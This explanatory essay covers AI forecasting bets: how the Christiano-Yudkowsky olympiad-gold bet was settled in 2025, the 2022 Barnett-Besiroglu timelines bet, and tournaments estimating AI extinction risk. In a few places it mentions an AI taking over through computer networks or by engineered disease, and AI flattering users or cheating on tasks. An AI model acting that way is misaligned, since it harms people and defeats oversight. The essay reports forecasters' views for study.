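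His figures imply that he thought an AI was twice as likely to win gold if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it wasn't, with chances of 12.8% and 6.4%. This follows from his 8% for gold overall and his change from 25% to 40% for transformative AI by 2040, which doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3. The change in his view of hard takeoff implies a slightly larger ratio, about 2.3. To be consistent, he would also have had to lower both probabilities a little if no AI won gold, to about 23.7% for transformative AI by 2040 and 28.3% for hard takeoff. He didn't announce these smaller changes, and all his figures were rough.

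Christiano also promised to give some credit to Yudkowsky's claim that the future is hard to predict. He thought people understood the near future well enough to be surprised by a gold medal. Being wrong about that would be evidence that his error bars were too narrow in general.

Then he listed what the result would not tell anyone much about:

- **Deep facts about intelligence.** He thought he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for theorem proving.
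- **Extrapolating trends.** Theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate.
- **Smooth progress in crowded fields.** Few people had invested in theorem proving, so a jump there would not contradict his belief that jumps become rare where many people compete.
- **Heavy investment in economically important uses of AI before the end.** Theorem proving had little economic importance.

He thought many other questions did bear on these matters, but he and Yudkowsky had not found one on which they disagreed. The last three items are central to his case for a gradual takeoff, so it is surprising that he would still have moved 20 percentage points towards a hard takeoff. In explaining this, he mentioned only social facts and engineering effort, and he didn't say how a result in a neglected field would show that these also determine the speed of progress in a crowded one.

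The announced updates depended on the medal. If an AI won gold in some of the years but couldn't solve the hardest problems, Christiano would update in the same direction but somewhat less. A silver or bronze medal would change nothing, and Yudkowsky would earn no credit for one unless he made a separate forecast about it. Without having thought about it, Christiano put the chance of "bronze or silver" at perhaps 20%.

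### The rules for the 2025 contest

In early 2025, traders on Manifold disagreed about whether a new model could settle the bet by solving the 2024 problems. One trader thought it could, as long as the model had never seen them. Another replied that a model built after that contest could not meet the condition "built before the IMO". The condition is there because problems and solutions become public after a contest and can end up in a model's training data. Christiano wrote that he would now judge the bet only on the 2025 olympiad, and that he expected Yudkowsky to agree.

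His longer comment on Manifold set out the rules. He would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had solved enough of that year's problems, fully correctly, to win gold. "Built" meant that the software existed, the computers it would run on physically existed, and somebody had chosen the version and settings for the attempt. The developers could not adjust the system after seeing the problems.

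The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in any formal system. If it used ordinary language, it could generate many candidates, but it had to choose one per problem for grading. If people first translated the problems into a formal language, the translation could not make them easier, and if the original problem asked for an answer, the AI had to find it. There was still no partial credit.

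Christiano expected a company to grade its own solutions, and he would accept its verdict if it looked defensible. He didn't want to argue over whether a solution deserved six points or seven. If the grading was seriously uncertain, he would estimate the probability that the solutions would have won gold at a real contest, with a competent team leader arguing the AI's case to the jury. He would lean against a solution so strange or long that nobody could tell how a jury would treat it.

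The system had 4.5 hours for each day's three problems. If a company reported times only for the problems its system solved, Christiano would assume that the system had divided its time equally among the problems it was still working on. For instance, a system that solved one problem almost instantly would have 2.25 hours for each of the other two, so he would accept a two-hour solution to either but reject a three-hour one. If the company gave no times and wouldn't clarify, and the system seemed to benefit from enormous amounts of computing, he would assume it had exceeded the time limit. He thought this last situation might come up, but doubted that most of the other complications would.

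He also ruled out making many full attempts and reporting the best. A system with a 2% chance of gold on each independent attempt would have an 87% chance of at least one gold in a hundred attempts. A company could still divide its computing power among a hundred approaches if an automatic rule chose between them, and separate companies could each make an attempt. If a company made its attempt within a week of the contest, Christiano would give it the benefit of the doubt about whether it had adjusted the system, but he would become more suspicious after that.

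### "Before the IMO" or "by the end of 2025"

These rules left Yudkowsky and Christiano with different deadlines. In November 2021 Yudkowsky gave a 16% chance of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", and Christiano also mentioned the end of 2025 when he said 4%. But Christiano's later forecast of 8% was for an AI built before the olympiad, and he used that wording when he wrote up the bet. If a lab built a system in October 2025 that could solve that July's paper without having seen it, the system would meet the terms of Yudkowsky's forecast but not Christiano's later one.

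Christiano's write-up hid another difference by leaving out part of a sentence from Yudkowsky's original comment. The omitted part said that the AI might show the capability on past olympiad problems kept out of its training. In 2025 Christiano wrote that letting an AI attempt any past olympiad at any time was "obviously not what we had in mind", and that he would have given it a much higher probability, though it was at least close to what Yudkowsky had written.

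Christiano preferred "before the IMO" because it was more precise and avoided arguments about whether a system had been fitted to the problems. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had never corrected that wording. He would have given a probability of about 10% if attempts on the 2025 paper were allowed until the end of the year. With Yudkowsky still at 16%, Yudkowsky would then have gained 0.68 bits from a gold medal instead of one. Christiano said he wouldn't love it if Yudkowsky claimed victory on the basis of an attempt late in the year, but it wouldn't be crazy, because they would have been predicting different events.

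The user who opened the Manifold market added his own rule that it would resolve as "yes" if either Yudkowsky or Christiano confirmed that an AI had succeeded, even if the other disagreed. In July 2024 he had changed the title from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025", and he said he would keep that deadline unless Yudkowsky told him otherwise. A trader asked Yudkowsky how likely he was to give a ruling, particularly on edge cases such as a gold medal with an unknown running time. Yudkowsky replied on Manifold that he expected he and Christiano would work out how the debate had settled, and that he hoped they would write it up in enough detail to resolve the market. He didn't say which deadline he had in mind.

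## How the Mathematical Olympiad bet was settled

### Silver in 2024

The first serious threat to Christiano's forecast came in July 2024, when Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems had together solved four of the six problems at that year's olympiad. AlphaProof produced formal proofs in algebra and number theory, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. They scored 28 points, which was in the silver-medal range and one point below gold. According to Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, people had translated the problems into a formal language by hand, and the systems took up to three days.

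Christiano's terms allowed the translation but not the running time, so the attempt would have failed even if it had scored the missing point. In his 2025 comment on Manifold, he said his main worry had been that a fairly traditional theorem prover would win gold in a year with a cutoff of 28 or lower. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard ad hoc problems in combinatorics. He wrote that the types of problem he had expected machines to solve were "a pretty good match" for what happened in 2024, and that solving them would be enough for gold in 10 to 20% of years.

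The result also nearly met the condition in Christiano's separate 4% forecast about the hardest problem, because AlphaProof solved problem 6. But his rule selected problem 3, which neither system solved, because problem 3 was combinatorics that year and problem 6 was a functional equation, which counts as algebra. A trader on Manifold later said the system had "arguably got lucky" with the functional equation, and Epoch AI described its solution to the one very hard problem it solved as brute force. Even if the rule had selected problem 6, Christiano could still have objected based on the time limit.

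### Gold in 2025

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved problems 1 to 5 of that year's olympiad. Google DeepMind announced the same result two days later for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. Each model scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the cutoff for gold, and neither solved problem 6. The Express Tribune reported that 67 of the 630 students won gold.

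Christiano had published his conditions before the contest, so we can check the two results against them.

| Condition | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Credible public announcement | Yes | Yes |
| Enough fully correct solutions for gold | Five; olympiad coordinators graded them | Five; three former medallists graded them for OpenAI |
| 4.5 hours for each day's problems | Yes, by its own account | Yes, by its own account |
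| One final proof per problem | Yes | Yes |
| System fixed before 15 July | No outside check | No outside check |
| Not the best of many full attempts | No outside check | No outside check |

Google had stronger evidence than OpenAI that its solutions had been graded properly. Google DeepMind (2025) said coordinators had marked them by the criteria they used for students, and Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO, confirmed the score. OpenAI did not take part in that process. According to an AFP report in the Himalaya Times (2025), an OpenAI researcher said that three former medallists had independently graded each proof. OpenAI published the proofs, so mathematicians could look for errors. Christiano's conditions allowed a company to arrange its own grading.

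The official grading of AI solutions was less orderly than the grading of students' work. Coordinators, who settle each student's marks with the team leaders, normally use confidential marking schemes, hear from team leaders and discuss the marks among themselves to keep them consistent. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes representatives of AI companies walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to evaluate solutions on the spot. It adds that no formal agreement or rules governed AI participation. Both models scored exactly 35, so they would have missed the medal with one point less, but Christiano had already ruled out quibbling over a single point.

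Nobody outside the companies could check how the models had produced their proofs. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quoted Dolinar as saying that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computing, any human involvement and whether the results could be reproduced. So the only evidence that the models kept to the time limit and had no human help is that the companies said so. Both companies announced their results within six days of 15 July, soon enough for Christiano to give them the benefit of the doubt about late adjustments.

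Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former olympiad gold medallist, thought people should be wary of such results. He imagined a team leader who gives the students several days for each problem, rewrites the questions in a more convenient form, offers hints, or lets all six students work together and submits only their best solution. If they solve nothing, the leader withdraws the team without telling anyone. Tao argued that students who might not reliably win bronze under normal conditions could reliably win gold under some of these. He declined to comment on any result that a company reported itself without disclosing its method before the contest.

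This is a strong objection to comparing the models with students, or with each other. It matters less for the bet, because Christiano's terms permitted some of the help on Tao's list. An AI could pursue many approaches in parallel and choose its own best proof, which Scientific American compared to students working separately and then submitting the best solution. Labs that failed and kept quiet didn't matter either, since Christiano would lose if any lab succeeded. His terms ruled out extra time, adjustments after seeing the problems and repeated full attempts. Tao was right that the public had only the companies' assurances on those points.

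Other groups' results make it less likely that both companies owed their success to hidden help. The AI company Harmonic solved the same five problems with a system that writes formal proofs. Huang and Yang's *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* reports gold-level results on the 2025 exam from public models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, using a procedure that checks and revises draft proofs. Their attempt came after the problems were public, so it could not have settled the bet under Christiano's rules, but it suggests that the models available in July were already close to gold level.

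The same public models did much worse with less help. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competitions before the problems can enter their training data, found that the models it tested scored below 40% on the 2025 olympiad, where a gold medal required 83%.

### How Christiano conceded

A week before OpenAI's announcement, Manifold's traders were not confident of a gold medal. Their market on the bet had fallen to 45% by 12 July, from 82% in a copy from May 2025. After the announcement, a commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reported that the price had jumped to 93%. The commenter thought the announcement was pretty close to a win for Yudkowsky but didn't meet the bet's standards yet. Another believed it already satisfied Yudkowsky's original wording about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025.

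A commenter later reported that the market had "resolved to yes, with Paul confirming". The comment doesn't quote Christiano, and Yudkowsky didn't give a ruling in the discussion below the post. The joint account that Yudkowsky had hoped for doesn't seem to have appeared, but the market needed confirmation from only one of them.

The public record of the settlement is thin, but there is little reason to doubt it. Christiano stood to lose, and as far as anyone could tell, the announcements met his conditions. A gold medal in July satisfied both versions of the deadline, so that disagreement no longer mattered and Yudkowsky gained his one bit.

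Some copies of a Manifold page also show a misleading date, "resolved Dec 9". The page is for a version of the market that Manifold ran for cash prizes and closed as "N/A" before the 2025 contest, so the date is not evidence of who won.

### Other markets on the same event

Markets with slightly different rules resolved the opposite way. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) depended on whether at least some people outside the lab could have used the winning model, and it resolved to no on 29 July.

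A much larger market, *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025*, used real money and had 929 traders and a volume of about $1 million. According to the first sentence of its rules, "yes" would pay out if any AI got a gold medal by the end of 2025. But the evidence had to come from the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize, and it had to show that an AI had won that challenge or prize. The AIMO Prize is a fund set up to encourage openly shared models that can win olympiad gold.

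The Grand Challenge was dormant, and Google and OpenAI had used closed models. In the last trades, "no" sold for 99.9 cents on the dollar, so traders evidently considered it the settled answer. Someone who correctly predicted what AI would be able to do could still have lost their whole stake if they had read only the first sentence of the market's terms.

If Yudkowsky and Christiano had kept the Grand Challenge's open-source rule, Christiano would probably have won.

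The same rules are still producing odd prices. Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* lists the same two sources, and in August 2026 "yes" traded at only 15 to 22%, although companies had already announced perfect scores at that year's contest. Only about $10,000 had been traded, so these prices reflect the views of few people.

### The forecast about the hardest problem

In 2025, problem 3 was number theory and problem 6 was combinatorics, so Christiano's rule selected problem 6. The problem is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2,025-by-2,025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The answer is far lower than the naive guess of 4,048. No language model found the right number or a proof.

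Christiano had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four years, and none did. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for this, although Christiano had invited him to bet on it, so their forecasts can't be compared on this question. If Yudkowsky had said 12%, for example, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, compared with the full bit he lost on the gold medal question.

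The result counts in favour of Christiano's firmest belief, that machines would fail on hard, ad hoc problems. He had said in advance that, in this case, a gold medal should change his views somewhat less.

The commenter who had served on a contest jury came closer to predicting this result of 35 points with problem 6 unsolved. But he was thinking of a dedicated program with built-in solvers for particular types of problem, and the winners were language models that wrote proofs in ordinary English.

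### How much the 2025 contest revealed

*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, argued that the gold medal revealed little about AI progress. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US olympiad team, on a scale where 5 is very easy by olympiad standards and 50 is "brutal". The olympiad normally has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. In 2025 the first five were rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and problem 6 was rated 50. Since 2000, only one other year had at least five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems were rated 50.

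AI systems could already solve problems as hard as the first five. In May 2025, Google announced that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the public could use, solved the 2025 problem rated 25 when *MathArena* gave it four attempts, each selected from 32 candidate solutions. But Problem 6 was much harder than anything an AI had solved. The 2025 olympiad had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so a system that had barely improved since May and one that had improved a great deal could both have scored 35.

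Epoch AI also read the proofs and found little that was new. Problem 3, the hardest that the models solved, is about a function that must satisfy a divisibility condition for every pair of positive whole numbers. Like people, the models solved it by substituting various numbers, including primes, and using the results to work out the answer.

Problem 1 was the easiest for people but was harder for the models. It concerns lines that together pass through every point of a triangular grid. A person can see that, in all but the smallest cases, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that side leaves a smaller triangle with the same structure, so only the case of three lines needs checking. Chen's solution makes this reduction in one sentence, while the two companies' models needed paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI suspected that the models lacked spatial intuition and had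 used extra thinking time to compensate.

If this analysis is right, Yudkowsky may have won partly because of the choice of problems. On an ordinary paper with two hard problems, a system that can solve only the easy and medium ones scores 28 points. That misses gold whenever the cutoff is 29 or higher, as it was in 2024. The 2025 models might have solved a less difficult hard problem, but the contest didn't include one. Christiano can't fairly complain, since he had raised his forecast to 8% to account for the chance that one of the four papers would suit machines.

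The analysis also measures progress from the spring of 2025, not from the date of the bet. When Christiano gave his 8% estimate, no system could reliably solve medium olympiad problems. Most of the evidence that a forecaster in 2022 lacked was available by May 2025, so the gold medal could settle the bet without surprising people who followed the field closely. Even so, the Manifold price of 45% shows that many of those people were unsure the models would be reliable enough at the olympiad.

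Epoch AI did concede that the models' reliability was an achievement. Each model could submit only one solution per problem, and both solved five in a row without a logical gap. A computer can automatically check a formal proof but not a proof in ordinary language, though experts agree closely on which proofs are valid. Training a model to meet such a standard could matter in other fields where people recognise good work but can't easily automate the checking. How far it carries over is uncertain, since experts in most fields agree much less than mathematicians do about what is correct.

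OpenAI's researchers thought the important news was the kind of system that had won. They said theirs was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one built for the olympiad, and credited its abilities to new methods for training on work that is hard to check. Google had relied on specialised systems and formal languages in 2024, but in 2025 it used a version of its general model that read the official questions and wrote its proofs in English within the time limit. In an article published by The Express Tribune, Junehyuk Jung, who won an olympiad gold medal in 2003, said the same idea could apply to research problems in fields such as physics.

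This reply counts against the idea that nothing changed between 2024 and 2025. Before the contest, Epoch AI itself had said that language models were worse at proofs than AlphaProof. But "general-purpose" needs some qualification for Google's model, because the company had trained this version of Gemini on theorem-proving data, among other things, and had given it good solutions to earlier problems and general tips for the olympiad. OpenAI disclosed much less about its training. The results show that a language model can reach gold without a formal proof checker, but not how much olympiad-style practice it needs.

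Under Christiano's terms for the bet, Yudkowsky would have gained the same one bit of epistemic credit whether the system was a narrow theorem prover or a general model.

### Perfect scores in 2026

A year later, at the olympiad in Shanghai, two Chinese companies claimed full marks for their AI systems. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0, a model from the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote), had scored 42 out of 42. Huawei announced the same score for its system Celia. Only seven of the 666 students did as well, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*.

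These claims appear to have better support than OpenAI's did in 2025. Xiaohongshu said that the companies received the problems only after the students had finished, had to submit solutions within a time limit and sent them to the olympiad's organisers for grading. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) reported that the rules also banned people from giving hints, editing answers or choosing among a system's solutions. These conditions would address several of Tao's objections, but the description of them comes mainly from Xiaohongshu, and neither company had published enough for outsiders to compare the systems' size, computing power or number of attempts.

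Several American and Chinese models also did extremely well in private tests, but these are weaker evidence. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, said he gave the problems to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and that all four scored 42. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded that test, and that only the Huawei and Xiaohongshu results went through the olympiad's own process.

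The grading noticeably affects the scores. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got full marks in Das's test but only 35 points in *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, a test by Cline, a company that makes AI coding tools. Cline gave 42 points to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 41 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The cheap model in Cline's title, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 30 points, one above the 2026 gold cutoff of 29. It solved only three problems completely, and its other nine points were partial credit. Under Christiano's rules, it would have scored 21 and missed gold. Kimi K3 would also have missed gold, dropping from 35 to 28.

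If the two official scores stand, AI systems solved every problem at the 2026 olympiad, including whichever one Christiano's rule would have selected as the hardest. His forecast about the hardest problem had expired a year earlier.

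## The 2022 offer to bet against short timelines

An olympiad gold medal was also one of seven conditions in a bet for money that Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered in April 2022, about two months after Christiano wrote up his own terms. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022) answered a LessWrong post, *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). People with short timelines expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon. The LessWrong post gave a probability of more than 30% that AI was three to seven years from "extremely dangerous levels of capability". Its author relied on a single week's papers and wanted the leaders of effective altruism (EA), a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk, to start campaigning among AI experts for limits on computing power.

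Barnett and Besiroglu thought the claim was strongly overstated and worried that the leaders would act hastily. A day after they published their offer, the person who had raised the alarm withdrew the call to action, calling it rash, but stood by their stated probability of roughly human-level AI.

### Seven conditions and two deadlines

Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these seven things would happen by the deadline.

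| Subject | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects | An average above 80% in every subject |
| Spending on one model | A single training run with more than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or with computing that would cost $1 billion from cloud providers |
| MATH, a set of competition problems for school students | An average above 90%, without a calculator or the ability to run code |
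| APPS, a set of programming problems | More than 80% of the competition-level problems solved with a single answer each, passing every test case |
| The olympiad | Gold by Christiano's criteria |
| Housework | A robot that washes dishes, unloads them and stacks them in a cabinet, with an error rate below 1% and in less than 120% of the time a person takes |
| Driving | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software |

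They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026. For 1 January 2030, they wanted three-to-one odds in their favour, so an opponent would risk $3 to win $1.

They chose these milestones over a date for AGI partly because people with different views of takeoff could all accept them. Barnett explained that even someone who expects AI to have almost no economic effect before a hard takeoff still expects it to do well on benchmarks (standard tests of AI performance) before then. A bet on economic growth would have excluded such people, as Yudkowsky and Christiano had found. Barnett also thought all seven tasks would be trivial for an AGI and very easy for a system a few steps short of one. He reasoned that if none of them was close, AGI could not be close either, unless it came "pretty much out of nowhere".

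Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on 2030.

### What the odds implied

The bet was harder for Barnett and Besiroglu to win than it may look because it combined seven conditions. If each event independently had a 23% chance of happening by 2026, the chance of seeing no more than one would be about 50%, the break-even point for a bet at even odds. So Barnett and Besiroglu could have been right that each milestone was unlikely and still have expected to lose. Correlation between the events would have helped them. If there were a 23% chance that all seven happened and otherwise none did, Barnett and Besiroglu would have won 77% of the time.

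Christiano had also wanted to bet on many events at once, but he would have scored each one separately. The 2022 offer had a single yes-or-no outcome for the whole list, and two of the events happening would have counted the same as all seven.

Unlike Christiano and Yudkowsky, these bettors did not have to publish their probabilities, but Barnett said he had a more than 50% chance of losing the 2030 bet. He took it because the odds made it worthwhile for anyone who saw more than a 25% chance of winning. His probability that at least two of the events would happen was therefore between 50% and 75%. Helm-Burger needed a probability above 75% to expect a profit. Even if he was certain, the likelihood ratio in his favour was less than 100/50, so his win provided less evidence than the one bit that Yudkowsky got for the olympiad. The two wins were also partly the same evidence, because both bets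 included the olympiad.

### Objections to the odds and the money

One commenter complained that the offer didn't contradict the alarm. The alarm had put the chance of dangerous AI at just over 30%, but nobody should take even the 2026 bet unless they thought its conditions had more than a 50% chance of being met. Barnett replied that the conditions fell well short of AGI, so a person who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance should give the conditions a much higher one. The commenter agreed that the probability should be higher, but saw no reason it had to be high enough to justify betting.

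The commenter was right about the 2030 version. Someone might give short timelines a 30% chance and be certain that at least two of the conditions would be met in that case. To reach the 75% needed for the bet, she would also have to think it 64% likely that at least two would be met if timelines were not short. She could sincerely share the author's alarm and still refuse the bet. The 2026 version was a better challenge in this respect, but its deadline came before most of the three to seven years had passed.

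Other readers thought money was the wrong stake, because someone who expects an AI catastrophe has little use for winnings that arrive just before or after it. One reader calculated that Helm-Burger's side of the bet offered a return of only 33% over eight years, or less than 4% a year, and said that people who feared a catastrophe would do better to spend the money now. Another concluded that a lack of takers would be weak evidence about whether timelines were short.

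Barnett and Besiroglu had partly anticipated this. They offered to replace the long bet with a series of two-year contracts, and the even-odds version ended in 2026 anyway. Commenters also suggested that the person expecting catastrophe could take the money up front as a loan. Helm-Burger didn't care much about the details because he wanted to show that he took his beliefs seriously. He was also betting on "frightening progress" towards a runaway AI by 2030, not on the runaway itself.

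Many LessWrong readers had short timelines, so it may still seem suspicious that only two took the bet. One reader later wondered whether people's real beliefs differed from the ones they talked about. Barnett, who hadn't noticed how weak some of the benchmarks were, gave the more charitable explanation that few readers had noticed either.

### Can benchmarks fall without general AI?

The most important objection was that the seven conditions did not measure how close AGI was. Several readers thought Barnett and Besiroglu had accidentally admitted to short timelines by giving AI roughly an even chance of passing expert-level tests within four years. One argued that AGI could not be very far away if AI solved any of these tasks without a trick only 14 years after the neural network AlexNet had started the deep learning boom.

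Barnett disagreed. He said that AI had been beating benchmarks since 2012 and that researchers had replaced each beaten benchmark with a somewhat harder one. He saw a "huge gap" between doing well on a handful of tests and reshaping the economy, and expected AI to pass all seven tests well before AGI.

This reply means he could lose the bet and still hold his long timelines, but it also weakens the bet as an answer to the alarm. If AI could meet the conditions decades before AGI, losing would not show that AGI was near. Winning would still have counted against short timelines, but only if AGI would have all these abilities, and some readers doubted that too. One wrote that an AI could take over the world through computer networks without being able to wash a dish. The person who raised the alarm expected something similar, with AI becoming extremely good at software engineering while its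 understanding of the physical world stayed close to the level of 2022. On that view, the robot and the Tesla could both keep failing until AGI arrived. Other readers pointed out that a company might build a dishwashing machine that no one would call intelligent, or that experts might be able to program a suitable robot in a weekend but never bother.

A person can also lose a bet on benchmarks without having a bad theory of AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* observes that some people have long timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor proxy for human-level AI, not because they expect scores to rise slowly. It gives Ege Erdil, a colleague of Barnett and Besiroglu, as an example. But Barnett and Besiroglu chose these benchmarks themselves and misjudged how fast AI would improve on them.

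### How the bet ended

Barnett's confidence lasted about three months. In the summer of 2022, Google announced that its language model Minerva had scored just over 50% on MATH. Barnett lowered his chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, which were the break-even points. He had also downloaded the problems for the first time, having relied until then on other people's descriptions, including those of the dataset's creators. He was embarrassed to find many simple exercises that required little more than substituting numbers. The earlier record of 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, a model that was already old and small. He concluded that MATH was surprisingly easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. A commenter who expected to beat him offered a second bet with a better test in place of MATH, but Barnett declined because he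 didn't want to do the research.

In November he said he would probably lose, and he later reviewed each condition. He had thought that guessing on MMLU scored 20% when it scores 25%, and scores were on track to pass 90% within a few years. Computing power for training had been doubling every six months, fast enough to meet the spending condition easily if it continued. The APPS test cases sometimes accepted incorrect programs. He thought Christiano might have exaggerated the difficulty of winning gold at the olympiad. He had meant the Tesla condition to represent human-level driving, but most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives. Only the dishwashing condition still seemed right to him, and he was "quite shocked" by how badly he had reasoned about nearly all the others.

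OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with an average MMLU score of 86.4%, and readers started to declare the bet over. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could have that average without scoring above 80% in all 57 subjects. He conceded on 16 March, although he didn't think he had lost yet. He thought that even a win would probably rest on a technicality, and he didn't want to spend years arguing with people who claimed victory early. Besiroglu conceded separately on 23 December 2023. One of the winners said that both men had paid him and that he would spend the money on equipment for AI safety research. He also kept the option of returning it if the future turned out better than he feared.

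So both men conceded before events had strictly decided the bet. They were right to, because language models passed 90% on MATH in 2024 and the olympiad gold medals of July 2025 met a second condition more than five months before the first deadline. The one plausible complaint is that the MATH result might not count, since the terms excluded any model that had trained on the test problems. A commenter cited a study in which models did worse after researchers changed the numbers in the problems. Another replied that new numbers can make a problem harder for people too, and that the study had not tested any people for comparison.

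It is less clear whether the other five conditions have been met. Models have continued to improve at MMLU and programming, but developers now mostly report other tests. The terms required a published score for every MMLU subject and for the hardest APPS problems. When a reader suggested that a planned British supercomputer costing £900 million might meet the $1 billion condition, Barnett said it would not, because only the computing for one training run counts. A reader who revisited the offer about three years later thought AI had met all the benchmark and mathematics conditions, but not the two about the physical world.

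In 2022, Barnett found it baffling that AGI could be near while robots still couldn't wash dishes. AI has since become much better at mathematics and programming without matching progress in housework. This fits the expectations in the alarm better than Barnett's, but it doesn't show that AI can become generally intelligent while progressing so unevenly.

### What the losers changed their minds about

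Barnett shortened his timelines in *Updating my AI timelines* (December 2022), which put his median for transformative AI at 2047 and the most likely year at around 2035. He defined transformative AI by growth in the world economy of more than 30% in a year, or something comparably significant. He said his median had been about 2070 by the looser standard of radically transforming the human condition. Over two years, his median for an AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved only from about 2030 to 2025.

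He listed several reasons for shortening his timelines, and losing the bet was not among them. ChatGPT had convinced him that language models could reason through long chains of steps more easily than he had thought. He had built a forecasting model with a median of 2037, and he trusted it more than his intuition. He had also underestimated how quickly companies might raise their training budgets, and he now expected regulation to delay AI by 3 to 10 years instead of 20. Nearly everyone else was shortening their timelines too, which he took as further evidence.

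After Barnett conceded, a reader told him he should accept the original alarm and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. He refused because he could imagine very impressive software taking a long time to change the world because of regulation or war. "My fundamental model hasn't changed here", he wrote, although he was much more impressed by current AI than before.

Traders in the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* at one point gave the pair an 8% chance of winning the 2026 bet. A comment on the market's page, evidently by one of the two losers, gave two reasons for this. The writer's "AI timelines were simply too long", and the writer hadn't thought carefully about the milestones or extrapolated the trends. If the second reason was the main one, the bet mostly tested how well the pair had researched seven benchmarks and products.

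Barnett's reputation changed as well. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a later debate in which he represented short timelines against Erdil. Barnett's median estimate for when US economic growth would exceed 5% a year was 2035 to 2040, about twenty years earlier than Erdil's. Growth of 5% in the US is a much lower threshold than 30% worldwide, so his estimate alone doesn't show that he had shortened his timelines again.

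Neither man moved towards the pessimists on alignment. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attacked the case Yudkowsky and Soares make in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They called its methods closer to theology than science, and argued that developers can make AI safer as engineers did cars and planes, by releasing successive versions and fixing the problems they find. They thought the most plausible dangers were those with precedents in existing systems, such as flattering users or cheating on tasks. Barnett has argued separately that language models' grasp of human values counts against the pessimists. Neither he nor Besiroglu stated a probability of catastrophe when they made the offer, so nobody can measure how far their views of the risk have moved since, but by 2025 both plainly rejected the pessimists' conclusion.

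## Forecasting tournaments that compared worried and unworried groups

Christiano and Yudkowsky compared their forecasts of a single event, and Barnett and Besiroglu bet on a single list. A tournament can compare many people on many questions, which makes it easier to tell good judgement from luck. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two studies with people who worry a lot about AI and people who worry much less. It collected their estimates of the risk that AI will wipe out humanity and their forecasts for the next few years, so it could check whether the risk estimates were related to the forecasts.

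### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts up to about two years ahead, mostly about politics and economics. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other possible causes of catastrophe. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them.

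Forecasts about extinction by 2100 are hard to reward because nobody will know for decades who was right. For questions about the years after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and those who came closest got the best scores. Participants could also win prizes for good explanations of their forecasts.

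Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000, by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

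The experts' estimate of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters were also far less worried than the moderates in the 2021 debates. Christiano's 22% was for an AI takeover, which people might survive, so it isn't directly comparable with any row of the table. Still, it is about ten times the probability that superforecasters gave to AI killing a tenth of humanity.

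In their written explanations, the less worried participants stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to spend resources hunting them down. They also expected governments to regulate AI and keep it away from critical systems. The more worried participants replied that an AI had many possible methods, from engineered diseases to attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. They thought people would hand critical systems over to AI because it would run them much more efficiently.

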